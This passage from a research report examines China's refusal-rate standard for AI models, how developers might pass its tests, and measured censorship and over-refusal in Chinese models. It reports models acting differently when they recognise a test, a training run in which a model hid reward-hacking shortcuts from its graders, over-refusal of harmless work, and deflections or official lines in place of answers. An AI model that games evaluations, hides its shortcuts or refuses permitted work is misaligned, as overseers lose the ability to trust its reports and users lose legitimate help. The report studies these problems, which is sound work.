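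When the model learned from the reasons alone, it answered 71 percent of the safe questions. Its rate of harmful answers stayed at 2 percent on one test set and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. With reasons that named the particular request, it answered 80 percent of the safe questions and gave harmful answers 4 to 5 percent of the time. Kim and Kim conclude that stock statements encourage a model to react to surface words, because the same phrase follows many different requests.

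A model that has learned from reasons alone tends to reply that something is illegal and dangerous, without stating that it refuses. A careful human checker would probably count that as a refusal, but a search for stock phrases would miss it. A developer that is unsure how officials will count refusals therefore has a reason to keep the apology, even though it makes over-refusal worse.

Training can also make a model less cautious on subjects the training doesn't cover. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a model to give psychologically informed refusals, and it did well on requests like those in its training data. But it refused only 17 percent of the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest, down from 59 percent before fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the model treated those questions as outside its scope. If a developer's question bank resembled the training data, the score would show only the improvement.

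### Has the model memorised the questions?

Test questions can enter the training data by accident, because many safety datasets draw on the same public sources. The *PsychoSafe* researchers found 37 of the 440 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public refusal test, in their training data and removed them before testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of ten safety classifiers, reports a 57.2 percent drop in performance on newly written prompts and suggests that the developers may have trained on public test questions.

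A drop like that does not prove memorisation, since the new prompts may have been harder. Rewording the old questions is a fairer check, but it can also mislead. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answered a question correctly and then failed on a rewording, as memorisation would predict. In many other cases they failed on the original and succeeded on the rewording, which memorisation cannot explain, because some models are just inconsistent. To show that a developer had trained on a question bank, an investigator would need to find that the model did better on the original wording much more often than it did better on the rewording.

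### When training on a test works

Training on test questions can still be a good way to improve a model. A question about why landlords should reject tenants from one province represents thousands of similar requests, and a model that learns to refuse it may learn to refuse the rest. Fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning as a high-leverage way to change the safety of Google's Gemini models, measured by both over-refusal and unsafe answers.

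Refusals often survive a change of wording. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven leading models on many versions of 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. Six of the seven gave harmful answers less often to paraphrased versions than to the main version. But paraphrasing weakened refusals on a second set of test prompts, and with about 900 versions of each request, three of the models answered at least one version of every request they had refused in its original wording. Safety training had clearly taught these models to refuse more than a fixed list of sentences, but their refusals did not cover every wording of a request.

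The experiment with 248 matched examples suggests that training on a bank should work well when each harmful request has a closely matched harmless one. The harmless examples were derived from the harmful ones, so the model could not tell them apart by subject or vocabulary and had to use the purpose of the request. The standard permits but does not require a developer to write its two banks this way, with a should-answer question for every should-refuse one. Training on such banks would teach the model a useful distinction.

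### Filters around the model

A keyword filter is the fastest way to raise a should-refuse score. If a model wrongly answers a question, the developer can add a phrase from it to the filter's blocklist, and the service will then refuse that question. The filter doesn't change the model, so questions on the same subject that contain no blocked phrase get the same answers as before.

The standard calls for these filters, and its appendix specifies a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Each of the eight risks under socialist core values needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. These minimums total 2,500 keywords, and the developer chooses the other 7,500. Clause 6.5 also requires services to monitor user input with keywords, classifiers or other means.

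Cloud companies sell such filters ready-made. Alibaba Cloud's guide *输入输出内容审核* explains how customers can add a content check to the models the company hosts, on top of the models' own safeguards. In its example, a user asks for a plan to rob a bank. The check flags the model's draft, and the user receives an error message saying that the output may be inappropriate. A classifier like this is less crude than a keyword list, but it too tends to miss kinds of question that its developers didn't train it on.

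Users can lose more than one answer when a service refuses a question. According to Bit Wise, the service usually then closes the chat. Clause 6.5 also requires services to announce a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. A history student whose essay questions keep matching the keyword list could therefore lose access to the service, and the refusal test would not measure that loss.

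A developer can correct a filter within minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer and may have side effects. Filters can also back up a model that refuses inconsistently. They are of limited help in passing the test where officials can switch them off, as with the unfiltered accounts that Guangdong requires.

### Approved answers

A service can replace the model's reply with an approved one instead of blocking the question. Volcano Engine sorts sensitive questions into three groups. Questions that cross a red line get fixed fallback wording. High-risk questions get the official position, and grey-area questions get that position with some further guidance on values. The company also temporarily tightens its review during breaking news and politically sensitive periods, so a refusal rate measured in a quiet week may not describe the service at those times.

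Qi, Xu and Wei (2025) built a similar system. A classifier labels each query as safe, unsafe, conditionally safe or needing focused attention. A second model then answers from a trusted, regularly updated collection of documents, so that users can trace the source of each statement. The classifier caught 99.3 percent of risky queries, and the system scored 100 percent for safety on the researchers' own set of high-risk questions. Neither figure measures how often the classifier flagged harmless queries, and the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would handle questions the researchers did not foresee.

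Approved answers can help with both halves of the refusal test, because fixed fallback wording is easy to recognise as a refusal and an official statement can count as an answer. The effect on users depends on the subject. A checked answer about which medicines are dangerous together is better for the user than one the model made up. But someone who asks why a government policy failed may be told that it succeeded, with no sign that the service has replaced the model's reply.

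### Deflections and easy questions

The standard does not define a refusal, so a checker may count very few refusals when a model changes the subject on awkward questions it should answer. Researchers have seen Chinese models do this on political topics. The user still gets no answer and may not realise that the service was avoiding the question, whereas after an open refusal they would know to look elsewhere.

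A developer that checks its model with an automatic grader could find that its score changes because of phrasing alone. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested how Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, scored different ways of declining the same prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The deflection "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976, close to the 0.999 for a standard refusal, but on at least one prompt the two scores differed by 0.99. A plain refusal, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that", produced gaps nearly as large.

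A developer can raise its score without changing the product by choosing easier questions. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1 percent of easy harmless questions and 12 percent of difficult ones. A should-answer bank with 400 easy questions and 100 difficult ones would give an expected refusal rate of 3.2 percent, which passes. With 200 easy and 300 difficult ones, the expected rate would be 7.6 percent, and the developer could honestly report either figure.

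An easy question bank also hides faults that the developer might have wanted to fix. The developer has to submit the bank, so officials can read it and ask harder questions themselves. This method therefore helps more with the developer's own report than with the official test.

### Withdrawing a feature

Removing a feature prevents a service from giving forbidden answers through it. In July 2026, two of China's largest consumer AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, withdrew the custom agents that let users create assistants, tutors, role-playing characters and companions with fixed personalities. Separate rules on humanlike AI services were due to take effect on 15 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that these rules target chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction, not agents for work and productivity.

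Doubao announced on 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July, and that users would not be able to view or recover the related data in the app after 15 October. Qwen announced the next day that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July. Qwen users lost their settings and past conversations. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

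Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments", so the link to the rules is inferred from the timing, but the inference is strong because three companies acted within weeks. The withdrawals went further than the rules did, removing a study tutor with a fixed personality along with the romantic companions. Checking millions of user-created characters individually would presumably have cost far more than removing them all.

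The refusal standard gives developers a similar option, because the question banks have to cover only the languages that a service supports. A developer whose model does badly in one language could raise its score by dropping support for that language and removing the questions in it from the bank. People who had used the service in that language would lose access to it, and no refusal rate would reflect that loss.

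### Why a developer might choose the cheaper method

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how rewarding one task can make a worker do another task worse. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. In refusal tests, the regulator is the employer and the developer is the worker. The measured task is doing well on the two question banks, and the unmeasured task is handling everybody else's questions well.

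The employer pays a fixed sum plus an amount α₁ for each unit of measured performance. The best value of α₁ is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task.
- C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they help each other.
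- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it.
- r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ₁² is how much luck affects the measurement.

Suppose B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and luck plays no part, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. If the tasks do not affect each other, the best reward is 1. If they compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.4, the best reward falls to 0.2. If the ratio is 0.6, the best reward is −0.2, so the employer would do better to discourage effort on the measured task. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.4, the best reward rises to 1.8. Luck in the measurement also makes the best reward weaker. In the model, the worker would put some effort into the second task without any reward, perhaps from pride in the work, and a strong reward for the first task draws that effort away.

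In a hypothetical case, a developer whose model fails the should-refuse test can either add a keyword filter or retrain the model on varied, matched examples.

| | Original model | With keyword filter | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should-refuse test: refused out of 300 | 270 (90%) | 294 (98%) | 288 (96%) |
| Should-answer test: refused out of 300 | 6 (2%) | 9 (3%) | 12 (4%) |
| New harmful questions: refused out of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 910 (91%) | 950 (95%) |
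| New harmless questions on sensitive subjects: refused out of 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 240 (24%) | 50 (5%) |
| Time needed | None | Two days | Two months |

The filter scores better on both tests because the developer chose its keywords from the should-refuse bank, and few of them happen to appear in the should-answer bank. A developer that cared only about passing would choose the filter, even though outside the banks it blocks nearly a quarter of the harmless questions and catches hardly any more of the harmful ones.

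Real developers have other reasons to care about the second task, since people who keep getting refusals can switch to a competitor, and officials ask questions that the developer has not seen. A developer also gains little by scoring far above a pass mark, unlike with a reward for every extra point. The two-task model is most useful for drawing attention to C₁₂. Time spent on predictable test questions is taken from everything else, but if the questions are varied enough that only a better AI model can pass, the two tasks become almost the same.

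### Models that recognise a test

A model may refuse more often in a test than in ordinary use because it recognises the test, even if nobody planned this. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A language model can pick it up from its training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests.

The reasoning that some models write out before answering may include a remark that the prompt looks like a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found such remarks in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of responses, depending on the model and the test. They then reduced the internal activity associated with the remarks, which made QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, refuse less often, even in responses that contained no such remark. The remarks themselves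 explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop, so an assessor who looked for them in the reasoning would miss most of the effect.

Some of the lost refusals may not have depended on the model recognising a test. About half of the drop came from internal activity that also supports refusing directly, so the experiment may partly have weakened the refusal mechanism itself. The researchers also examined three training stages of another model, OLMo 3, which remarked on testing much more often after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning. If that is typical, evaluation awareness may grow as developers do more of this training.

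An earlier study, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), found that making Qwen3 less aware of testing raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 20.1 to 41.8 percent. Awareness can also increase compliance, because a model may treat a test as an exercise without consequences and do what the examiner asks. In the study, unmodified models carried out hypothetical tasks far more often than real ones.

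How often a model refuses seems to depend on the kind of test it thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) took reasoning in which Qwen 3 32B mentioned a test, and compared what the model wrote next with and without the sentence that mentioned it. Among responses that did not mention testing again, keeping a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points, while keeping one about a test of the model's abilities made no significant difference. The paper cautions that this comparison does not cleanly isolate the cause, because responses that mention testing again may differ in other ways from those that do not.

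These effects range from about four points to more than twenty, though the experiments altered the models in ways that ordinary use does not. Even the smallest effect would matter for a pass mark, because a model that refused 96 percent of should-refuse questions in a test and 92 percent in ordinary use would pass without meeting the standard in ordinary use. Blunt questions about subversion or prejudice, asked one at a time with no context, are probably among the easiest tests for a model to recognise.

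### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Penalising a visible sign of bad behaviour can remove the sign but leave the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes an example involving reward hacking, where a model satisfies the grader through a shortcut without doing the task properly. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

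During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less.

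This was one small run, and it did not involve refusals. But a refusal count also depends on how a reply looks. If a developer trained its model to stop openly refusing should-answer questions, the model might learn either to answer them or to deflect them. The measured refusal rate would fall by the same amount either way.

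## How do models built under the Chinese rules behave?

Chatbots from Chinese companies refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than American ones do. When they do answer, their replies are more often short, wrong or a recital of the official position. They seldom refuse ordinary work, although a leader's name in a document can trigger a refusal. Researchers have measured these patterns in several ways. But nobody has shown that the 95 and 5 percent pass marks caused them, and some existed before the pass marks did.

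### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions. They based the questions on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

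| Model | Year | Refused when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% |

Under this rule, a long lecture on government policy counts as an answer, so Pan and Xu also measured length and accuracy. The Chinese models generally gave shorter replies, even excluding refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, meaning they missed the key facts, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 percent, within the GPT models' range.

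The inaccurate replies disputed the question, left out the main point or invented something. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a model may make such a mistake because it has little information about the subject.

Weaker technology or different customers might also explain why Chinese models refuse more. To check this, the researchers looked separately at 30 of the 145 questions, on less sensitive subjects that people in China can read about through Baidu's censored search engine. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and their gap with the American models was much smaller. A model that was merely weak or cautious should have refused the sensitive and less sensitive questions at similar rates.

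Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, as we would expect if censored Chinese text had shaped its training, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese models and the others.

Some refusals affect people with no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Consumer apps may also restrict users more than these figures show, because Pan and Xu tested the models through the direct connections that programmers use. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, it responded to some questions by proposing a new topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the chat history.

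### The same request in China and abroad

A model that refuses many political questions may be cautious about politics everywhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tests this by changing only the place in a request. For example, a request for help with a petition about tax reform might name two Chinese cities, two Canadian cities, or two invented towns. The test has 72 requests for each kind of place, all lawful and peaceful. The table gives the results in English.

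| Model | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Extra refusals when the user wanted to organise people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 42 points |
| Average of these four | 86.1% | 24.0% | 27 points |
| Average of four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 14.5 points |

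The Chinese models refused 28.5 percent of requests set in invented towns, close to the rate for foreign cities, so they were reacting to China and not simply to a named place. Kimi gave a detailed plan when asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

Half of the requests were for help organising people, for example for a strike, a boycott or a public meeting. The rest were for help with something one person could do alone, such as writing an opinion article. The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of the organising requests and 32.6 percent of the solo ones. When the user supported the government, they still refused 53.7 percent of organising requests, compared with 23.6 percent of solo ones. For non-political events such as a charity book drive, the refusal rate was only about 8 percentage points higher for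 organising requests.

This resembles what earlier researchers found on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models are less selective, and refused 42 percent of requests to write criticism that involved no organising. But when the researchers asked them only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-organising 95 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China.

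Under the standard's refusal clause, a model should answer anything that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out illegal content, so it should write an article supporting the government's minimum-wage policy. But the four models refused nearly a quarter of the solo requests from government supporters, almost five times the limit for should-answer questions. If these models passed the official test, probably either their should-answer banks contained much easier requests or the models behaved differently in Chinese.

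The American models also refused more when a request concerned China, so Chinese regulation cannot fully explain that pattern. In a separate test of requests for help with abuses of power, such as rigging an election, the Chinese models refused 88.8 percent and the American ones 64.7 percent. But GPT-5.5 refused 89.7 percent, more than DeepSeek or Qwen, while Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 20.7 percent. The gap between the groups was larger for these requests than for equally harmful non-political ones, but the paper tested only eight models, so that difference could be due to chance.

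### Avoiding a question without refusing it

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, setting a request in China raised the four Chinese models' rate of open refusals by only 18.4 percentage points, compared with about 62 points in English. The hedged replies mentioned earlier were much more common in Chinese, but they account for only about a third of that difference.

A model can also state an official position instead of refusing. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek's R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On some subjects it gave a stock reply without writing out any reasoning. It said it could not answer a question about the significance of Tiananmen Square, and it responded to one about the history of Taiwan's independence movement by declaring that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

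The researchers gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and another language model, and removed any that one of three American models treated as harmful. They kept about 10,030 that drew a stock reply from R1. R1 gave the official line in 97.3 percent of these cases and openly refused in 2.7 percent, so a count of open refusals would have missed almost all of the censored replies in this sample. The percentages do not show how often R1 censors political questions in general, because the sample included only replies that the researchers had already classed as censored.

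The filtering step was necessary because a question can be both political and dangerous. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects. Many of those prompts were harmful in themselves, so refusals would have revealed little about Chinese restrictions. A should-refuse bank can have the same mixture, and a high score would then partly reflect caution that developers in most countries share.

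A model can also omit information without any sign of it. Noels and colleagues examined models' descriptions of 2,371 political figures. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the person was Chinese. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused, but was among the models that most often omitted a crime or achievement that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned.

The evidence on omissions about Chinese figures is thin, because the models agreed on a crime to mention for only nine of the 57 people born in China. Some of the omissions may also result from brevity, since Wenxiaoyan wrote shorter answers, as did Claude, an American model with a high omission rate.

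Almost any direct answer about Taiwan's status takes a side. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about it in Chinese and English. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, counted an answer as a pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's phrases. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suspects that DeepSeek deliberately aimed Beijing's position at foreign readers, but ten questions are far too few to show that.

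### Complying by refusing and complying by answering

The separate content test in the Chinese standard accepts either a refusal or a safe answer, and models differ in which they give. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese. They are not the researchers who wrote OR-Bench.

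Of the questions, 2,100 came from a public suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, two of the bodies that drafted the standard. Legal scholars wrote the other 203, which concern the Chinese constitution. Three AI judges voted on whether each reply complied with the February 2024 version of the standard and whether it was a refusal. On 249 sample questions, their verdicts on compliance matched the majority view of three legal experts 98.8 percent of the time, although the experts agreed with one another less consistently.

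The models fell into four groups:

- Some complied with the rules largely by refusing doubtful questions.
- Others, including models in Alibaba's Qwen family, complied while answering more of the questions.
- Yi-34B and Mistral, both from before 2024, refused less and often broke the rules.
- The rest refused often but still gave too many unacceptable answers.

The last group shows that a high refusal rate is weak evidence of compliance, because a model can refuse many acceptable questions and still answer the ones it is required to refuse.

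The table gives results for ten of the models. For the last column, the researchers gave each model the text of the constitution and scored how well it applied that text to the case. A bare refusal usually scored zero.

| Model | Country | Replies that complied | Score for applying the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | US | 98.3% | 93% |
| Qwen3 | China | 98.0% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 | China | 96.8% | 94% |
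| GPT-5.1 | US | 95.7% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 91.6% | 100% |
| Gemma2-27B | US | 89.0% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-7B | China | 86.4% | 30% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | US | 84.2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | US | 76.0% | 39% |
| Yi-34B | China | 73.2% | 58% |

Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. Claude-4.5, which had not gone through China's filing process, scored higher than any Chinese model in the table. A developer can evidently reach a high score with a capable model and general safety training, at least on direct questions like these. The Chinese models still did better on average, especially on the constitution and socialist core values, and the two groups were closer on commercial matters.

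Developers can download the 2,100 questions and train on them, so some scores may reflect familiarity with the questions. The benchmark also does not report refusals separately for questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer, so its refusal rates cannot be compared with either pass mark.

The legal experts did not treat every partial refusal as a refusal. When asked how a public relations team could use false information to damage a company's reputation, GLM-4.7 declined to give instructions but explained how such campaigns work and how to recognise them. The experts judged this an acceptable answer. A checker applying the official pass marks could reasonably have counted it as a refusal, and the developer would have wanted that result if the question came from a should-refuse bank.

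### Refusals in ordinary work

Political filters can block work unrelated to politics. For *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave 20 models passages from companies' annual reports and asked about topics such as revenue and cash flow. The eight models from Chinese companies refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08 percent, and the other 12 models never refused.

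The refusals were concentrated on a few companies. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The service returned the error "Content Exists Risk". GLM 5 refused questions about Ralph Lauren, apparently because the American clothing company's report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The model also refused a question about a Thai energy company, and Spörer could find no reason for it.

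A refusal rate of 0.08 percent is far below the 5 percent limit. Most analysts would never notice it, but one who covers Kweichow Moutai would notice immediately. Eighteen refusals about one company count the same towards the limit as 18 refusals spread over 18 companies.

Refusal rates are much higher when researchers choose harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *AOR-Bench*, the test of spoken requests described earlier, MiMo-V2-Omni from the Chinese company Xiaomi refused 45.4 percent of them, nearly as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. But the small text model Qwen-2.5-7B, also from Alibaba, refused fewer than 1 percent of harmless prompts in the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas.

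Tests translated from English may miss the phrases that matter most in China. *CSSBench* (2026) points out that many borderline English questions depend on idioms, such as "killing" a process, while Chinese filters may react to indirect political references. It therefore includes harmless questions written to sound natural in Chinese.

In 2023, a user asked Ernie Bot whether 200 jin (100 kilograms) of wheat was heavy, and the chatbot suggested trying another question. Xi Jinping has said he carried that much wheat as a young man, and people mock him by mentioning "200 jin of wheat". Voice of America reported the exchange, and *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲* ("Innovation and censorship in Chinese large language models"; Ito and Takaguchi, 2024) reproduces it in a collection of similar cases.

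### Downloaded models and hosted services

A restriction in a model's weights is present in every copy of the model, including copies that foreign companies download and build products on, whereas a filter around a service affects only that service's users.

Ito and Takaguchi separated the models' own behaviour from the effect of outside filters by running downloaded copies on their own computers. They asked eight Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama 50 sensitive questions, three times each. The Chinese models avoided 15.2 percent of the questions and the Llama models 0.16 percent. No Chinese model avoided much more than 30 percent. Larger models in the same family generally avoided more questions and did better on tests of general ability, so the extra caution had not visibly made them less capable.

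A low refusal rate did not make Llama reliable. When asked about Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democratic reform, Llama 2 described it as a constitution that the Chinese Communist Party had issued in 1921. Judged by refusal rate alone, that false answer would score better than an honest refusal.

The Japanese results show that downloaded Chinese models were already avoiding political questions in 2023, although Naseh and colleagues knew of no case before R1 in which restrictions like these persisted in a model that people could run privately. R1's consistency in reciting the official position seems to be newer. The earlier models more often apologised or said that, as AI models, they could take no political stance.

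Hosted services can add their own restrictions. When Spörer used Kimi K2.6 through its developer's API, the service rejected 20 of the financial questions as high risk. Six of these were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when he used the same model through another company's API. Three other Chinese models refused nothing in the study, but Spörer tested them only through outside companies, so their developers' own services might have refused some questions.

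A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and how a user accesses it. Officials in Guangdong ask for accounts with and without filters, so they could compare the two directly. An outside researcher who tests only the downloaded model, or only the app, could reach a quite different conclusion about the same product.

### Did the pass marks cause these patterns?

Two kinds of rule could have produced the refusals. China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, prohibit broad classes of content but set no refusal rate. The numeric requirements came later, in draft in October 2023 and in final form in February 2024. A company might make its model refuse because the content is illegal, because officials will test the model, or because the model has to reach a 95 percent refusal rate.

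Pan and Xu found some evidence that the general rules had an effect. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused much less than the later Chinese models. American models changed little over the same period. But ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less, and one model is a weak basis for a comparison. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

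We can learn even less about the effect of the pass marks from these results. BaiChuan and Ernie Bot, the other Chinese models from 2023, refused 60 and 32 percent of the questions before the February 2024 document existed. DeepSeek, tested in 2025, refused 36 percent. If the pass marks had greatly increased political refusals, we might expect DeepSeek to refuse far more than the earlier models, but its rate falls between those two. The companies differ in so many other ways that the pass marks could still have had an effect that this comparison doesn't show.

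Ito and Takaguchi give further evidence that the behaviour came first. Five of the eight Chinese models they tested appeared before October 2023. They also describe slides that the founder of the Chinese security company 360 presented in June 2023. The company's chatbot checked both the user's words and the model's reply for sensitive terms, ended the conversation if it found one, and updated its list every ten minutes.

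Deflection is just as old. In July 2023 the New York Times reported that Ernie Bot had answered a question about 4 June 1989 by suggesting a change of subject. The 5 percent limit came later, so it cannot have started the practice, but it may have encouraged it since, because it gives developers a reason to avoid open refusals.

Cui and colleagues suggest that Yi-34B and Mistral complied poorly because they appeared before the February 2024 document, but the models' age is a simpler explanation. Newer models are generally more capable and have had more safety training, so age would produce much the same pattern even if the standard had no effect. In the same results, recent American models also comply well, although their developers had no need to meet the Chinese standard.

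The same benchmark allows a rough check on whether the 95 percent requirement itself makes models refuse more. The should-refuse bank has to cover discrimination as well as socialist core values, so a strong effect should appear in both. But discrimination was the only category in which Chinese and foreign models did not differ significantly in how often they refused. This is some evidence that politics affects refusals more than the numeric requirement does. The evidence is not strong, because developers everywhere train models to refuse bigoted requests, which leaves little room for a Chinese rule to increase refusals.

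Companies also face pressures unrelated to a refusal rate. In October 2023, shares in the Chinese company iFlytek fell by almost 10 percent at one point after reports that its AI had criticised Mao. Ito and Takaguchi saw no sign that the authorities punished the company, but other developers could see that a similar incident might hurt their own share price. During a CAC campaign in 2025, 360 and another company improved the software they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content, according to an official report that Pan and Xu quote.

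Training data is another possible cause. Decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model may learn little about them and pick up official phrases for the rest. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which even Western models, which no regulator had tested, avoided topics banned in China when the question was in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when it was in Traditional Chinese.

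### What evidence would isolate the number?

The most direct evidence would be copies of the same model from before and after filing. A researcher could ask both the same questions, with the same settings and with filters switched on and off. If the second copy refused more, something in the filing process would be responsible. To separate the effect of the pass marks from that of officials' other demands, the researcher would also need to know why the developer made each change. For example, a developer's note that the model had scored 93 percent and needed two more points would be far more informative than the two copies alone.

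Economists often look for the effect of a threshold by checking whether results pile up just beyond it. The filing form asks for the model's refusal rate, and the CAC had accepted 1,245 services by the end of October 2026. Suppose 400 of them reported should-refuse rates between 95 and 97 percent and only 20 reported rates between 93 and 95. That pattern would be hard to explain without the pass mark. But companies could have produced it by choosing easier questions or redrawing their samples, so a researcher would have to retest the models with new questions to learn whether their behaviour had changed.

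The effect of the pass marks could also be tested by comparing kinds of request. The law forbids discrimination, commercial violations and invasions of privacy, but the standard does not require the should-refuse bank to cover commercial violations or privacy. If the pass marks affect behaviour, refusals of discriminatory requests should have risen more after February 2024 than refusals of requests for trade secrets or private information. Researchers could test this on old downloadable models, but they would have to allow for general improvements in safety training, perhaps by measuring the same change in foreign models.

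Comparing models that must be filed with models that need not be is harder. Ito and Takaguchi considered a before-and-after study of the rules but decided against it, because most of the Chinese models came out after the government had published the rules or begun to enforce them. The pass marks also haven't changed, so there is no change to study. If a later version of the standard raised the 95 percent mark to 98 and left the content rules alone, researchers could test the same companies' models from before and after the change.

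None of the studies described here has the filing data or matched copies of a model. Companies have earlier versions of their models and test records, and the CAC has the refusal rates that companies reported and its own test results, but neither has published them in a form that would answer the question.

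## What happened when cars and air quality were judged by numeric tests?

No public data show whether China's refusal tests have improved models or only their scores. Regulators have judged cars and city air by numbers for much longer, and researchers can compare those official figures with independent measurements. The official fuel consumption of new cars in Europe fell by more than a third between 2006 and 2014. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, estimate that about 65 percent of the improvement after regulation began was false. The rest was real, so the test did improve the cars, but by much less than the official figures showed.

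### How a laboratory emissions test works

A professional driver runs the car on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill, following a set schedule of speeds and accelerations. The laboratory collects the exhaust and uses it to calculate the car's fuel consumption and how many grams of each pollutant it emitted per kilometre.

A fixed driving schedule makes cars comparable, but it covers only a small part of how people drive. The table compares two official schedules with a hilly road route near Los Angeles. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on that route, which are described below.

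| | Former European test | Main US test | Road near Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10.9 km | 17.8 km | 59.1 km |
| Average speed | 33 km/h | 34 km/h | 52 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 91 km/h | 113 km/h |
| Share of time at 50 to 90 km/h | 14% | 20% | 56% |
| Difference between lowest and highest point | None | None | About 1,000 m |

The United States adds shorter tests for aggressive driving and for air conditioning in hot weather, but these follow fixed schedules too. An engineer who has the schedule knows every acceleration the engine will have to make. They can tune the engine for those moments and accept worse results in conditions the tests don't cover, such as a long climb.

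### The Volkswagen case

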